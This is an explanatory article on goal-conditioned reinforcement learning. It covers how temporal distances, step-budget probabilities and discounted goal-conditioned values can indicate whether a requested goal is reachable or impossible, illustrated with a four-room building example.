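# Estimating Whether a Goal Can Be Reached: Temporal Distances, Quasimetrics and Goal-Conditioned Values

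## Agents that are told which state to reach

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to pursue many different goals on request. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game character learns a single task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of the desired result each time, such as a position for a box on a table, a location in a building, or a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. It has to find the actions that produce that result itself.

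An agent's chance of reaching a requested state depends on how far away that state is, which the request doesn't specify. The state may be one move away, a hundred moves away, or unreachable, and if the goal is given as a photograph, the image doesn't show which. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the distance from the agent's current state to its goal.

### States, actions and policies

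A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a robot arm that pushes a box, it would list the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and of the box. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *transition* is the resulting step to the next state. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so the theory assigns a probability to each next state, given the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

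A building with four rooms illustrates all of this. Two-way doors join room A to room B and room C to room D. The agent can also jump down from B into C, but it cannot climb back up. The state is the room the agent is in, an action is a choice of exit, and each move takes one step. The agent can get from A to D in three steps, through B and C, but it cannot get from D to A.

A goal-conditioned policy has two inputs, the present state and the goal. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s; g)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Every transition has a cost until the agent arrives, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. If each move costs 1, the best policy reaches the goal as soon as possible, and the lowest total from A to D is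 3. From D to A, the total grows for as long as the agent keeps moving. The definition allows any state as a goal, even if no route leads to it.

In the simplest case, the goal is a full state or an image of one. A goal can also be less specific. In the robot experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the goal was a position for a box or puck, with some tolerance, and the final posture of the arm did not matter.

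A robot that observes its surroundings through a camera, rather than as a list of coordinates, is given its goal as an image too. There are far more possible images than states, and Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* that with images "not all inputs represent valid states". A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost all combinations of values give noise. Even among the few that look like real scenes, some show scenes that the environment can never produce.

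### Learning from recordings

Trial and error is slow, and on a real robot it can cause damage. Much current work therefore uses *offline data*, a fixed set of recorded trajectories from which the agent learns without acting. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains on recordings of camera images and actions, without rewards or stated goals. The recorded behaviour need not be good, as long as it covers enough of what can happen. In one task, TwoRoom, a dot must pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. The data for this task are 10,000 recordings, averaging 92 steps, of a simple script that headed for the door and then for the target, with some noise added.

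Recordings like these have no goals attached, and in recordings that do, the agent often misses them. The standard remedy is *hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues explain with the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

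Suppose an agent in the building starts in B with the goal of reaching A, but takes the wrong exit, falls into C and walks on to D. The recorded trajectory is B, C, D. A common reward scheme gives 0 for a move that ends at the goal and −1 for any other move. With A as the goal, both moves get −1, and the agent learns almost nothing about how to reach A. If the goal is changed to D and everything else stays the same, the rewards become −1 and 0, and the trajectory correctly demonstrates how to get from B to D in two steps. Relabelling the first move with C as its goal gives a one-step example from B to C, and the second move on its own is a one-step example from C to D.

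The trick is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The drop leads from B to C whatever the agent's goal was. The learning algorithm must, however, be able to use actions that its own policy would not have picked for the new goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) also assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that some function maps each state to the one goal it fulfils.

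Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a row of *n* bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent must match a target row. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. On longer rows, random flipping almost never reaches the target, so nearly every move earns −1. With relabelling, the algorithm solved rows of up to 50 bits. In three simulated robot tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing), the underlying algorithm could not solve any without relabelling.

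Relabelling gives no examples of impossible goals, because every goal it adds is a state that the recorded agent went on to reach. The trajectory B, C, D will never yield the example "from C to A", and neither will any other recording made in that building. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, regard this as a hidden risk: agents learn efficiently about goals they have experienced but are left prone to error on others. The original failed goals, where the data contain any, are of limited help, because a run of −1s looks the same whether the goal was far off or could not be reached.

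### From a goal image to actions

One widely used way to turn a goal image into behaviour is to run a new search for actions each time, using two neural networks and no goal-conditioned policy.

The *encoder* turns a camera image into a short vector of numbers, the *latent state*. Maes and colleagues encode an image of 224 by 224 pixels as 192 numbers. The *world model* takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Because its output is also a latent state, it can use its own predictions as input to predict several steps ahead. Maes and colleagues train the two networks together on the recordings. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a general-purpose image network as its encoder, leaves it unchanged, and trains only the world model.

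The *latent planner* then works as follows. It encodes the present image and the goal image. It draws a few hundred random action sequences, lets the world model imagine where each one ends, and scores each by the squared distance between the imagined end and the goal:

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted latent state after the last of $H$ steps and $z_g$ is the encoded goal image. The planner keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. This search goes by the name of the cross-entropy method. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences a round, keep the best 30, and run 10 to 30 rounds. Each plan covers 25 actions in the environment. The agent carries it out, takes a new picture and plans again.

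This procedure cannot reject a goal image as unreachable. One of the 300 sequences always has the lowest cost, however high that cost is, and *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that latent distance alone determines the ranking. If the image shows a place that does not exist, the encoder still turns it into 192 numbers, the planner picks the sequence that ends closest to them, and the agent starts to act. Zhao and colleagues find the same problem in planners that generate their own intermediate targets. They write that many of these planners assume any target they can generate is reachable.

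Even the best plan often ends far from a goal that the agent can reach, so a large leftover cost does not show that the goal is unreachable. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of a robot's hand and objects from the target. When plans looked five steps ahead, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. An expert controller finishes these tasks in 16 to 53 steps, so twenty steps is not unusually far.

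*Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. An agent can move only along the curve of points $(x, x^2)$, from (−1, 1) to a goal at (2, 4). The squared distance to the goal is 18 at the start and 20 at (0, 0), which the agent must pass through. A planner that minimizes this distance only a few steps ahead never reaches the goal, even with perfect predictions and a perfect search, because moving along the curve toward the goal at first increases the distance. To an observer, the agent looks the same as one whose goal is impossible to reach.

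A small leftover cost can also mislead, because two rooms may look alike and have no route between them. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that favour such shortcuts, which are short in latent space but unavailable in the environment. In all these cases, the cost measures how much two encoded pictures resemble each other, but the agent needs to know how many steps lie between two states. The paper defines the ideal quantity as the smallest number of steps from the present state to the goal, or infinity when no route exists. In the building, it would be 3 from A to D and infinite from D to A. Planners don't have this number in advance, so a network has to learn an estimate of it, and the main difficulty is learning a good one.

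Published success rates are little help in judging how serious the gap is, because the usual tests use goals that are reachable by design. Maes and colleagues take the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, which they say "ensures that the goal is reachable". Zhou and colleagues sampled goals for their block-pushing task that could be reached within 25 steps. Liu and colleagues used goals 100 to 150 actions away, but again within one recording. An agent could do very well on all of these tests and still pursue any impossible goal it was given.

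### Five goals in one building

The agent's data cover only rooms A, B, C and D. A corridor leads from D to room F, but no recorded trajectory used it. Room E has no way in or out. P is a picture of a room that does not exist. The agent is in C, and its user may give it any of five pictures.

| Goal | Route from C | In the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| D | one step | yes |
| F | two steps, by way of D | no |
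| A | none, because the drop is one-way | yes |
| E | none, because the room is sealed | no |
| P | none, because there is no such room | no |

A and F are the awkward entries. A appears often in the agent's data, but the agent can never return to it. F is two steps away, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from E. Nasiriany and colleagues cautioned that their learned estimate of how close the agent could get to a goal in a given time was reasonable only for goals similar to the states in its training data. E, F and P do not meet that condition.

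The same problems occur outside toy buildings. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments in a simple game in which the player collects a sword and a shield and can never put either down. Once the player has the sword, every state without it can no longer be reached, like room A. A network that generates targets for this game can also produce a picture with no player in it, which is a target like P.

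Someone with the floor plan can tell which goals are reachable, but the agent has only its recordings and a picture. Can an estimate learned from the recordings separate the impossible goals, A, E and P, from D and F, and can it do so before the agent moves? Trying each goal would settle some cases, but an agent in B that goes looking for E may jump down the drop and then be unable to reach A as well.

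## What it means for a goal to be reachable

"The agent can reach F" may mean that it is certain to arrive, that it has some chance of arriving, or that a better-trained agent would arrive. Each reading is a condition on the *hitting time*, the number of steps until the agent is first at the goal. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, a method for choosing the goals of an exploring agent, write it as

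$$\tau_g = \inf\{t \ge 0 : s_t = g\}$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. The formula picks out the earliest $t$ at which the agent is at $g$. If there is no such $t$, the hitting time is infinite. From room C, along the shortest routes, it is 1 for D and 2 for F. For A, E and P it is infinite whatever the agent does.

These are single numbers because nothing in the building happens by chance. If the moves or the agent's choices are random, the hitting time is random too. It may be 5 on one attempt, 12 on the next and infinite on a third, so a claim that the goal is reachable has to specify how often, and how soon, the agent must arrive.

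### Some chance, certainty and expected time

Three policies start at C, and the goal is F. The first takes the direct route through D. The second picks a random exit in every room. The third uses only moves that occur in the recordings, so it walks back and forth between C and D and never enters the corridor.

| Condition | Formula | Direct route | Random exits | Recorded moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
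| Some chance of arriving | $\Pr_\pi(\tau_F < \infty) > 0$ | yes | yes | no |
| Certain to arrive | $\Pr_\pi(\tau_F < \infty) = 1$ | yes | yes | no |
| Some chance within 2 steps | $\Pr_\pi(\tau_F \le 2) > 0$ | yes | yes | no |
| Certain within 2 steps | $\Pr_\pi(\tau_F \le 2) = 1$ | yes | no | no |
| Finite expected time | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau_F] < \infty$ | yes (2 steps) | yes (4 steps) | no |

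The random agent first goes to D, since C has no other exit, and then has an even chance of taking the corridor or going back. It arrives within two steps half the time and within four steps three quarters of the time. It will eventually arrive, but no fixed number of steps guarantees it. With D as the goal, every answer is yes for all three policies. With A, E or P as the goal, every answer is no, whatever the policy.

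Some of these conditions imply others. If the agent is certain to arrive within a fixed number of steps, its expected hitting time is finite, and if its expected hitting time is finite, it is certain to arrive eventually. The reverse implications can fail. Any chance of never arriving makes the expected hitting time infinite, so it is infinite for an agent that reaches the goal 99 times in 100 and otherwise falls into a pit with no exit. It can also be infinite when arrival is certain. An agent that steps left or right at random along an endless corridor will reach the next door with probability 1, but the average number of steps is infinite. This case needs infinitely many states. In a finite building, a policy that looks only at the current room and is certain to arrive does so in finite expected time.

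Yang and colleagues use two of these conditions in one paper. In their problem statement, a goal is reachable if some policy gets there in bounded expected time. Their proof that impossible goals have a value of zero assumes that every policy has zero probability of reaching them. They point out that some goals fall in between because the agent reaches them only rarely or only in infinite expected time. These goals aren't reachable under their definition, but the proof doesn't apply to them.

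For a study of impossible goals, the weakest condition is the natural one, because "impossible" should mean that nothing the agent could do has any chance of working. A goal $g$ is reachable from a state $s$ if

$$\max_\pi \Pr_\pi(\tau_g < \infty \mid s_0 = s) > 0$$

and otherwise it is impossible from $s$. The maximum is over all policies, so the limits of any particular agent do not enter into it.

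### Step budgets

In practice an agent has limited time, so the useful quantity is the probability of reaching the goal within a *step budget* of $h$. In *C-Learning*, Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020) train a network to estimate this probability. They count arrivals within *at most* $h$ steps because the probability of being at the goal after *exactly* $h$ steps can be erratic. For example, an agent that moves one square at a time on a chequered floor can stand on a square of the opposite colour to its starting square only after an odd number of moves, so the probability of being there is zero for every even $h$.

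Someone who knows the environment can calculate the best achievable probability, $p_h(s)$, one step at a time:

$$p_h(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The value is always 1 at the goal itself, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. With A as the goal, only A has a value above zero at $h = 0$. At $h = 1$ room B does too, because one of its exits leads to A. Nothing changes at $h = 2$, since no other room has an exit to A or B. Each round depends only on the one before, so nothing will change in any later round either, which proves that A can never be reached from C or D.

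If the number of states is finite, the calculation always determines whether a goal can be reached. With $n$ states, any route longer than $n-1$ moves visits some state twice, and the agent could skip the loop. So if no route of $n-1$ or fewer moves exists, the goal is unreachable. Zhao and colleagues built their sword-and-shield game partly because they needed an exact answer for every target to measure the error of a learned estimate. The calculation can't be run for a robot with a camera, because there is no list of states to run it on.

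Naderian and colleagues prove that more time never lowers the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. It can lower the probability for a particular policy, though. Their policies receive the step budget as an input, so a badly trained one might head for the goal when given ten steps and away from it when given fifty.

The best policy can also change with the budget. Naderian and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose goal is on the far side of a cat. Suppose the direct path takes 3 steps and the mouse survives it 80% of the time, while a detour takes 9 steps and is safe. The direct path is best with a budget of 5 steps, but with a budget of 9 the mouse can take the detour and be certain of arriving. To choose between speed and safety, they set a fraction and take the smallest budget whose success probability is at least that fraction of the highest probability any budget allows.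 At a fraction of 0.75 the mouse takes the direct path, and at 0.9 it takes the detour.

### Real states out of reach, and states that do not exist

Goals can be impossible for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues sort the single-state targets that a planner may generate into three classes, relative to the state $s$ where the agent is:

- *Feasible* targets are real states that some policy can reach from $s$, in any number of steps. F is feasible from C even for an agent with a budget of one step.
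- *Temporarily infeasible* targets are real states that no policy can reach from $s$, although some policy could reach them from elsewhere. A is one of these from C.
- *Permanently infeasible* targets are "states" that do not belong to the environment, so no policy reaches them from anywhere. P is one of these.

"Temporarily" is a misleading word for A, because however long an agent in C waits, A will not come back within reach. The label is right only in that A would be feasible from B. Plainer terms are *unreachable* for A and *non-existent* for P.

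In the sword-and-shield game, picking up an item makes some states unreachable. The player crosses a grid with patches of lava and needs both items to fight a monster. The states fall into four groups: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. A player who picks up one item first can never reach a state with only the other. A player with both items cannot reach the other three groups, which make up about three quarters of the game's states.

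Some non-existent targets in this game look ordinary, unlike the screen with no player. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a player surrounded by lava. The screen contains only legitimate pieces, but the game never produces it. One network they trained to propose targets generated non-existent states about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5% of the time.

A state can also be out of reach because of where the agent started. In one of Yang and colleagues' test grids, the agent begins each episode in one of three rooms separated by walls. The other two rooms exist, and the agent may have explored them in earlier episodes, but it can't reach them in this one. Room E is like this if the agent sometimes starts there. If it never does, E counts as unreachable if the description of the building includes it and as non-existent if not, and the agent can't find out which.

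Chance can also make states unreachable. Another of their grids has squares where the agent moves at random half the time, and a room that it can't leave once it has entered. A goal can therefore be reachable at the start of an episode and impossible ten steps later, even if the agent made no mistake. Any estimate of reachability must use the agent's current state and be updated as the agent moves.

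### Reachable goals and familiar goals

Whether a goal is reachable depends on the environment and on where the agent is. Whether it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the goals in the training data, depends on what somebody happened to record. The two properties vary independently:

| | In the recorded data | Not in the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | D from A | F from C |
| **Impossible** | A from D | E and P from any of the other rooms |

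A detector of unfamiliar goals would flag F, E and P and accept D and A. For an agent in C, it would be wrong about both F and A. Better detection of unfamiliar images would not correct either error, because the detector already classifies F correctly as unfamiliar and A as familiar.

In every pair that hindsight relabelling produces, the goal is reachable from the state. For other pairs of recorded states, the data may not show whether the goal is reachable, as *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) stresses. Suppose one recording goes from A to B, another goes from B through C to D, and A cannot be reached from D. No single recording connects A and D in either direction, but D can be reached from A in three steps. The paper's method therefore treats such pairs as unlabelled rather than as examples of unreachable goals.

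Familiarity is also a matter of degree, whereas reachability in this sense is all-or-nothing. P may be a collage of features from A and D, and it may look more like the training data to a neural network than a photograph of F does.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the door from D to the corridor sticks, and each push has a 1% chance of opening it. F is still reachable under the definition, but how reachable it is depends on what happens after a failed push. If the agent can push again, it is certain to get through eventually, after 100 pushes on average. Its chance of success is about 10% after 10 pushes and 63% after 100, and it takes 459 pushes to exceed 99%. If the first failed push drops the agent into a pit, its total chance of success is 1% and its expected hitting time is infinite.

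The condition "above zero" can't be used literally with a learned estimate, because a network seldom outputs exactly zero even for impossible goals, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues discarded any imagined next state that their learned feasibility evaluator gave less than a 5% chance of occurring in one step. A next state that follows once in a hundred times is feasible by their definition, but with an accurate evaluator they would discard it. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep bad data out of training, but less so if the rare state is the goal the user asked for.

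*A goal that stands for several states.* Suppose the agent's goal is "a room with a fireplace", and A, D and E each have one. From C, A and E are out of reach and D is one step away. Theorem 4.1 of Zhao and colleagues covers this case. For a set of states $G$, let $G^-$ be the same set without the members that are impossible from the present state. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every budget $h$,

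$$\Pr_\pi(\tau_G \le h) = \Pr_\pi(\tau_{G^-} \le h)$$

where $\tau_G$ is the number of steps until the agent is first in any state of the set. The reason is simple. To arrive in the set, the agent has to arrive at some particular member, and impossible members add nothing to its chances. The goal "a room with a fireplace" is exactly as reachable as D, and a set is impossible only if all its members are.

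The theorem shows that adding non-existent states to a target does no harm in planning, but a user who had room A in mind may still find the agent in D. A photograph can cause the same confusion. If E looks exactly like B, a picture of E is also a picture of B, so an agent in A can reach the goal, though perhaps not in the sense the user meant.

Researchers often deliberately expand a single goal state into a set of states by allowing some tolerance. Naderian and colleagues note that in many continuous environments the probability of reaching a state exactly is zero, so they count the goal as reached when the agent is within a small radius of it. Without some such rule, nearly every goal for a real robot would count as unreachable.

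This also limits Theorem 4.1. The argument relies on the chances of the impossible members adding up to zero, which is guaranteed only if those members can be listed one by one. Suppose a robot's hand stops at a random point along a line. Its chance of stopping at any exact point is zero, so every point counts as impossible, yet it stops in the left half of the line half the time. Removing all the "impossible" points would leave nothing of the left half, even though the robot often reaches it. The problem does not arise in the finite grids that Zhao and colleagues use, but for a physical robot one has to assess a region as a whole.

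Tolerance doesn't necessarily make an unreachable goal reachable. Zhao and colleagues tested targets that also included the neighbouring squares, up to five in total. A player with both items still couldn't reach a target without the sword, because moving to the next square doesn't remove the sword. A tolerance measured in pixels could give a different result, since a screen with the sword in the player's hand may differ very little from one without it.

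A goal can be reachable in the environment even if the agent cannot reach it. F is reachable from C, but the agent that uses only recorded moves will never get there. Similarly, in the annotation guide of *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a subgoal is feasible if the software, files and system state would allow an agent that takes appropriate actions to achieve it. A missing file or a bug in the application makes the subgoal infeasible, but repeated failure by the agent does not.

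The paper by Zhao and colleagues contains both notions. A target belongs to the feasible class if *some* policy can reach it, whereas their formal measure is the probability that a *given* policy arrives within a budget. So F can be in the feasible class and still have a feasibility of zero for this agent. A user deciding whether to train the agent further or give the job to another one needs to know whether any policy could succeed, while a user about to run the agent now needs to know whether its current policy will. Further training can make F reachable for this agent, but no policy can reach A, E or P.

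## Goal-conditioned values and the effect of discounting

Most goal-conditioned agents already learn a score related to whether a goal can be reached. This *goal-conditioned value* estimates how well the agent will do at reaching a given goal from a given state, and the agent uses it to compare actions. It depends on the rewards and on a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A typical choice is 0.99, which reduces a reward by 1% per step.

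### Two ways to reward arrival

Researchers use two reward schemes. Under the *arrival reward*, the agent gets 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that. If the shortest route takes $d$ steps and nothing happens by chance, the reward shrinks $d$ times, so the best achievable value is

$$V = \gamma^d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = \frac{\log V}{\log \gamma}$$

Under the *step penalty*, the agent gets −1 for every step until it arrives. The penalties shrink with delay too, and they add up to

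$$V = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = \frac{\log\left(1 + (1-\gamma)V\right)}{\log \gamma}$$

The relabelling example in the first section gave no penalty for the final move, which lowers this count by one. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses both conversions to get distances from agents that other researchers designed. Three of the five kinds of agent it tested learn from the step penalty.

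An agent with an impossible goal never collects the arrival reward, so its value is 0. Under the step penalty it pays forever, and the endless sum comes to $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 at a discount of 0.99. Both convert to the logarithm of zero, an infinite distance. For the agent in room C, the exact values are:

| Goal | Steps from C | Arrival reward | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.99 | −1 |
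| F | 2 | 0.9801 | −1.99 |
| A, E, P | never | 0 | −100 |

Subtracting 1 from the arrival value and dividing by $1-\gamma$ always gives the step-penalty value, even in random environments, so the two schemes contain the same information.

### What an exact value guarantees

When chance plays a part, the value of a policy $\pi$ under the arrival reward is an average over attempts:

$$V^\pi(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^{\tau_g}\right]$$

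Here $\tau_g$ is the hitting time. An attempt that reaches the goal adds a positive amount, however late, and any other attempt adds 0.

The theorem about impossible goals in *SUN* follows almost immediately. If every policy in a class has zero probability of ever reaching $g$ from $s$, then the value of $g$ from $s$ is 0 under all of them. Yang and colleagues need this result because their exploring agent picks its own goals, scoring each one by its value divided by the number of past visits. A room the agent cannot enter therefore scores 0, whereas an agent that looked only for rarely visited places would keep choosing such rooms. The agent's current state always has a value of 1, so at least one candidate always scores higher than the impossible ones.

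The converse is also true: any goal that is reachable in the sense of the previous section has a value above zero under some policy. An exact value, maximized over all policies, would therefore determine whether each goal is reachable. The theorem's condition matters because a value of zero only rules out reaching the goal with the class of policies considered. If that class contains only policies that stick to recorded moves, F has a value of 0 from C, just as A does.

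The learned value of an unreachable goal is only approximately zero. In two test grids where Yang and colleagues knew exactly which squares were reachable, their agent still chose some unreachable goals, mostly early in training. It did so about an eighth as often as an agent that chose goals by novelty alone. The candidates were all states that the agent had visited in an earlier episode, so the experiment covers goals like A and gives little evidence about goals the agent has never seen.

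Their agent also checks the value while pursuing a goal. In a deterministic environment, each step along a shortest route divides the exact value by $\gamma$, so the value should rise all the way to the goal. If it falls below its level when the agent chose the goal, the agent drops that goal and picks another, but by then it has already moved.

### How a network learns the values

*Temporal-difference learning* trains a network to match each estimate to the discounted estimate one step later. Under the arrival reward, the value at the goal is 1. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $V(s,g)$ towards $\gamma V(s',g)$.

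Suppose the goal is D and all other estimates start at 0. The move from C to D raises the value of C to 0.99. The move from B to C then raises the value of B to 0.9801, and the move from A to B raises the value of A to 0.9703. The moves can come from different recordings, so the agent can learn the three-step route from A to D even if no recording contains all of it.

Now let the goal be A. The recordings contain only moves from C to D and from D to C, so the two estimates must satisfy $V(C) = 0.99\,V(D)$ and $V(D) = 0.99\,V(C)$, which is possible only if both are 0. If the network starts with a false estimate of 0.5 for both rooms, each round of updates multiplies it by 0.99. The estimate is 0.18 after 100 rounds and takes 459 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Without a discount, any equal pair of values would satisfy the equations, and the false estimate would never shrink.

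This correction happens only if the training data include moves out of C with A as the goal, and relabelling within a single recording never produces that combination. Some methods also draw goals at random from the whole dataset, as Jeon and Lee (2026) do in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Random draws can include A but never F, E or P, which are not in the data, so the network's output for those goals is a guess based on similar-looking inputs.

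Most states offer several actions, and the value should reflect the best one. Estimating the value of every action and taking the highest is risky with offline data, because the data does not include the results of some actions, and the highest estimate is often too high by accident. A single overestimate for an exit that does not exist could make A seem reachable from C.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, describe a common alternative called implicit Q-learning. It uses an additional estimate, $Q(s,a,g)$, for the value of taking a particular action $a$ first. The network learns $Q$ from recorded moves and then fits $V$ to the $Q$ values of recorded actions alone, by minimizing an *expectile* loss:

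$$\ell_\kappa(u) = \left|\kappa - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a,g) - V(s,g)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the loss weights errors in both directions equally, and $V$ settles at the average value over recorded actions. At $\kappa = 0.9$ it penalizes a $V$ that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, which pushes $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action.

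For example, suppose the recordings contain a good action with value 0.9 and a bad one with value 0.5, equally often. The average is 0.7, while $\kappa = 0.9$ gives 0.86. If only one recording in ten took the good action, $\kappa = 0.9$ would give 0.7, and $\kappa = 0.99$ would give 0.87. So $\kappa$ has to suit the quality of the data. In random environments the method is also over-optimistic because it can treat a lucky outcome as the result of a good action, as a later section explains.

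Long routes are also difficult because each estimate inherits the errors of the one after it. Park and colleagues call this build-up of errors one of the main obstacles to learning long tasks. Jeon and Lee shorten the chain of updates by repeatedly halving a recorded route and learning the short pieces first. The value of a route is the product of the values of its halves, so a 500-step route needs 9 levels of combination instead of up to 500 consecutive updates. On five of the hardest long tasks in a standard benchmark, the best average score rose from 55 to 64.

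### Distant goals and impossible goals

Even a well-trained network is slightly wrong, and for distant goals a slight error is enough to distort the estimated distance. The table assumes a discount of 0.99 and the step penalty. Its last two columns show the distance the conversion formula gives when the network's output is off by 0.5, which is 0.5% of the range from −100 to 0.

| True distance | Exact value | Distance if the output is 0.5 too high | Distance if the output is 0.5 too low |
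|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.56 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 100 | −63.40 | 99 | 101 |
| 500 | −99.34 | 444 | 642 |
| 1,000 | −99.996 | 526 | undefined |
| impossible | −100 | 527 | undefined |

Up to about 100 steps, the error hardly matters. At 500 steps, the exact value is only 0.66 away from the value of an impossible goal, so an error of under one per cent can erase the difference. At 1,000 steps, the two values are indistinguishable in practice. "Undefined" means that the output fell below −100, where the formula would take the logarithm of a negative number.

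Opryshko and colleagues avoid such results by clipping the converted distance so that it is never negative or infinite. This makes sense for their purpose of planning through states from the dataset. But an infinite distance is the only output that would mark a goal as impossible, so after clipping, an impossible goal gets a large finite distance.

Their measurements agree with the arithmetic. A route through a third state can never be shorter than the true shortest distance, so they measured how far the converted distances broke this rule. Among groups of three states that the network estimated to be all close together, the average violation was between 0.002 and 3.1 steps, depending on the agent. Over all groups of three, it was 575 to 588 steps. Some of that is ordinary learning error, but whatever the cause, a distance of several hundred steps read from such a network is not good evidence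 that a route exists.

A discount closer to 1 makes it easier to tell distant goals from impossible ones. At 0.999, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −394, against −1,000 for an impossible one. But it also reduces the contrast between nearby options. Naderian and colleagues give the example of a goal 5 steps away and a bad first move that costs two extra steps. At a discount of 0.99, the arrival values of the good and bad moves are 0.951 and 0.932, so the network has to be accurate to about 0.01 to choose correctly. At 0.999 it has to be accurate to about 0.001. False optimism also fades more slowly at 0.999. The estimate for room A would take about 4,600 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its starting value, instead of 459.

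### Chance and delay in one number

A low value can mean that the goal is many steps away or that the agent is unlikely to reach it. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.5, and otherwise never reaches it, has a value of $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.452$. An agent that is certain to arrive in 79 steps has about the same value, $0.99^{79} \approx 0.452$. At this discount, halving the probability of success lowers the value as much as adding about 69 steps.

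The sticking door from the previous section shows that converting a value into steps can be misleading. With a 1% chance per push and unlimited pushes, the agent needs 101 steps on average to get from C to F, but its value converts to 70 steps. The converted number is never higher than the average, because discounting gives early arrivals more weight than late ones. If the first failed push drops the agent into a pit, the value converts to 460 steps, although the agent either arrives in 2 steps or never does.

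Yang and colleagues prove what a value does guarantee about the chance of arriving within $n$ steps:

$$\Pr_\pi(\tau_g \le n) \ge V^\pi(s,g) - \gamma^{n+1}$$

A value of 0.452 means that the agent has at least a 0.226 chance of reaching the goal within 147 steps and at least a 0.452 chance of ever reaching it. Both bounds hold for the gamble and for the 79-step route, where the true chances of ever reaching the goal are 0.5 and 1. For a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 500 steps, the lower bound on the chance of ever reaching it is only 0.0066. A high value is therefore good evidence that a goal is reachable, but a low value is weak evidence that it isn't.

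### Asking about a step budget

The remedy is to ask how likely the agent is to arrive within $h$ steps, with no discount at all. The three cases then come apart:

| | Half chance in 10 steps | Certain in 79 steps | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0 |
| Chance within 10 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance within 79 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Values with a time limit predate this remedy. Nasiriany and colleagues used a network that predicted the negative of the policy's distance from the goal after $t$ steps, so 0 meant arrival. Their planner chose intermediate goals to bring the worst prediction over all legs of the route as close to 0 as possible. A weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the distance measure. Naderian and colleagues objected that straight-line distance is a poor guide for a car that cannot turn sharply, since the car may need many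 manoeuvres to reach a spot right beside it.

*C-Learning* estimates a probability instead of closeness. Its *cumulative accessibility function*, $C^*(s,a,g,h)$, is the probability of reaching $g$ from $s$ in at most $h$ steps by taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. It obeys the recursion from the previous section, with the first action as an extra input. In the example with the 5-step goal, the good first move has a probability of 1 within 5 steps and the bad one has 0, so the network still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than a half. This advantage exists only at the right step limit $h$. With 7 steps allowed, both moves succeed, so the agent has no reason to prefer the good one.

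Naderian and colleagues first tested the trade-off between speed and safety on a frozen lake, a 7 by 5 grid with holes, where the agent slips sideways a fifth of the time. With 6 steps allowed, the agent took the direct path and risked falling into a hole. With 24 steps, it went around. The two rival methods each learned a single route. However, some training runs never found the safe route.

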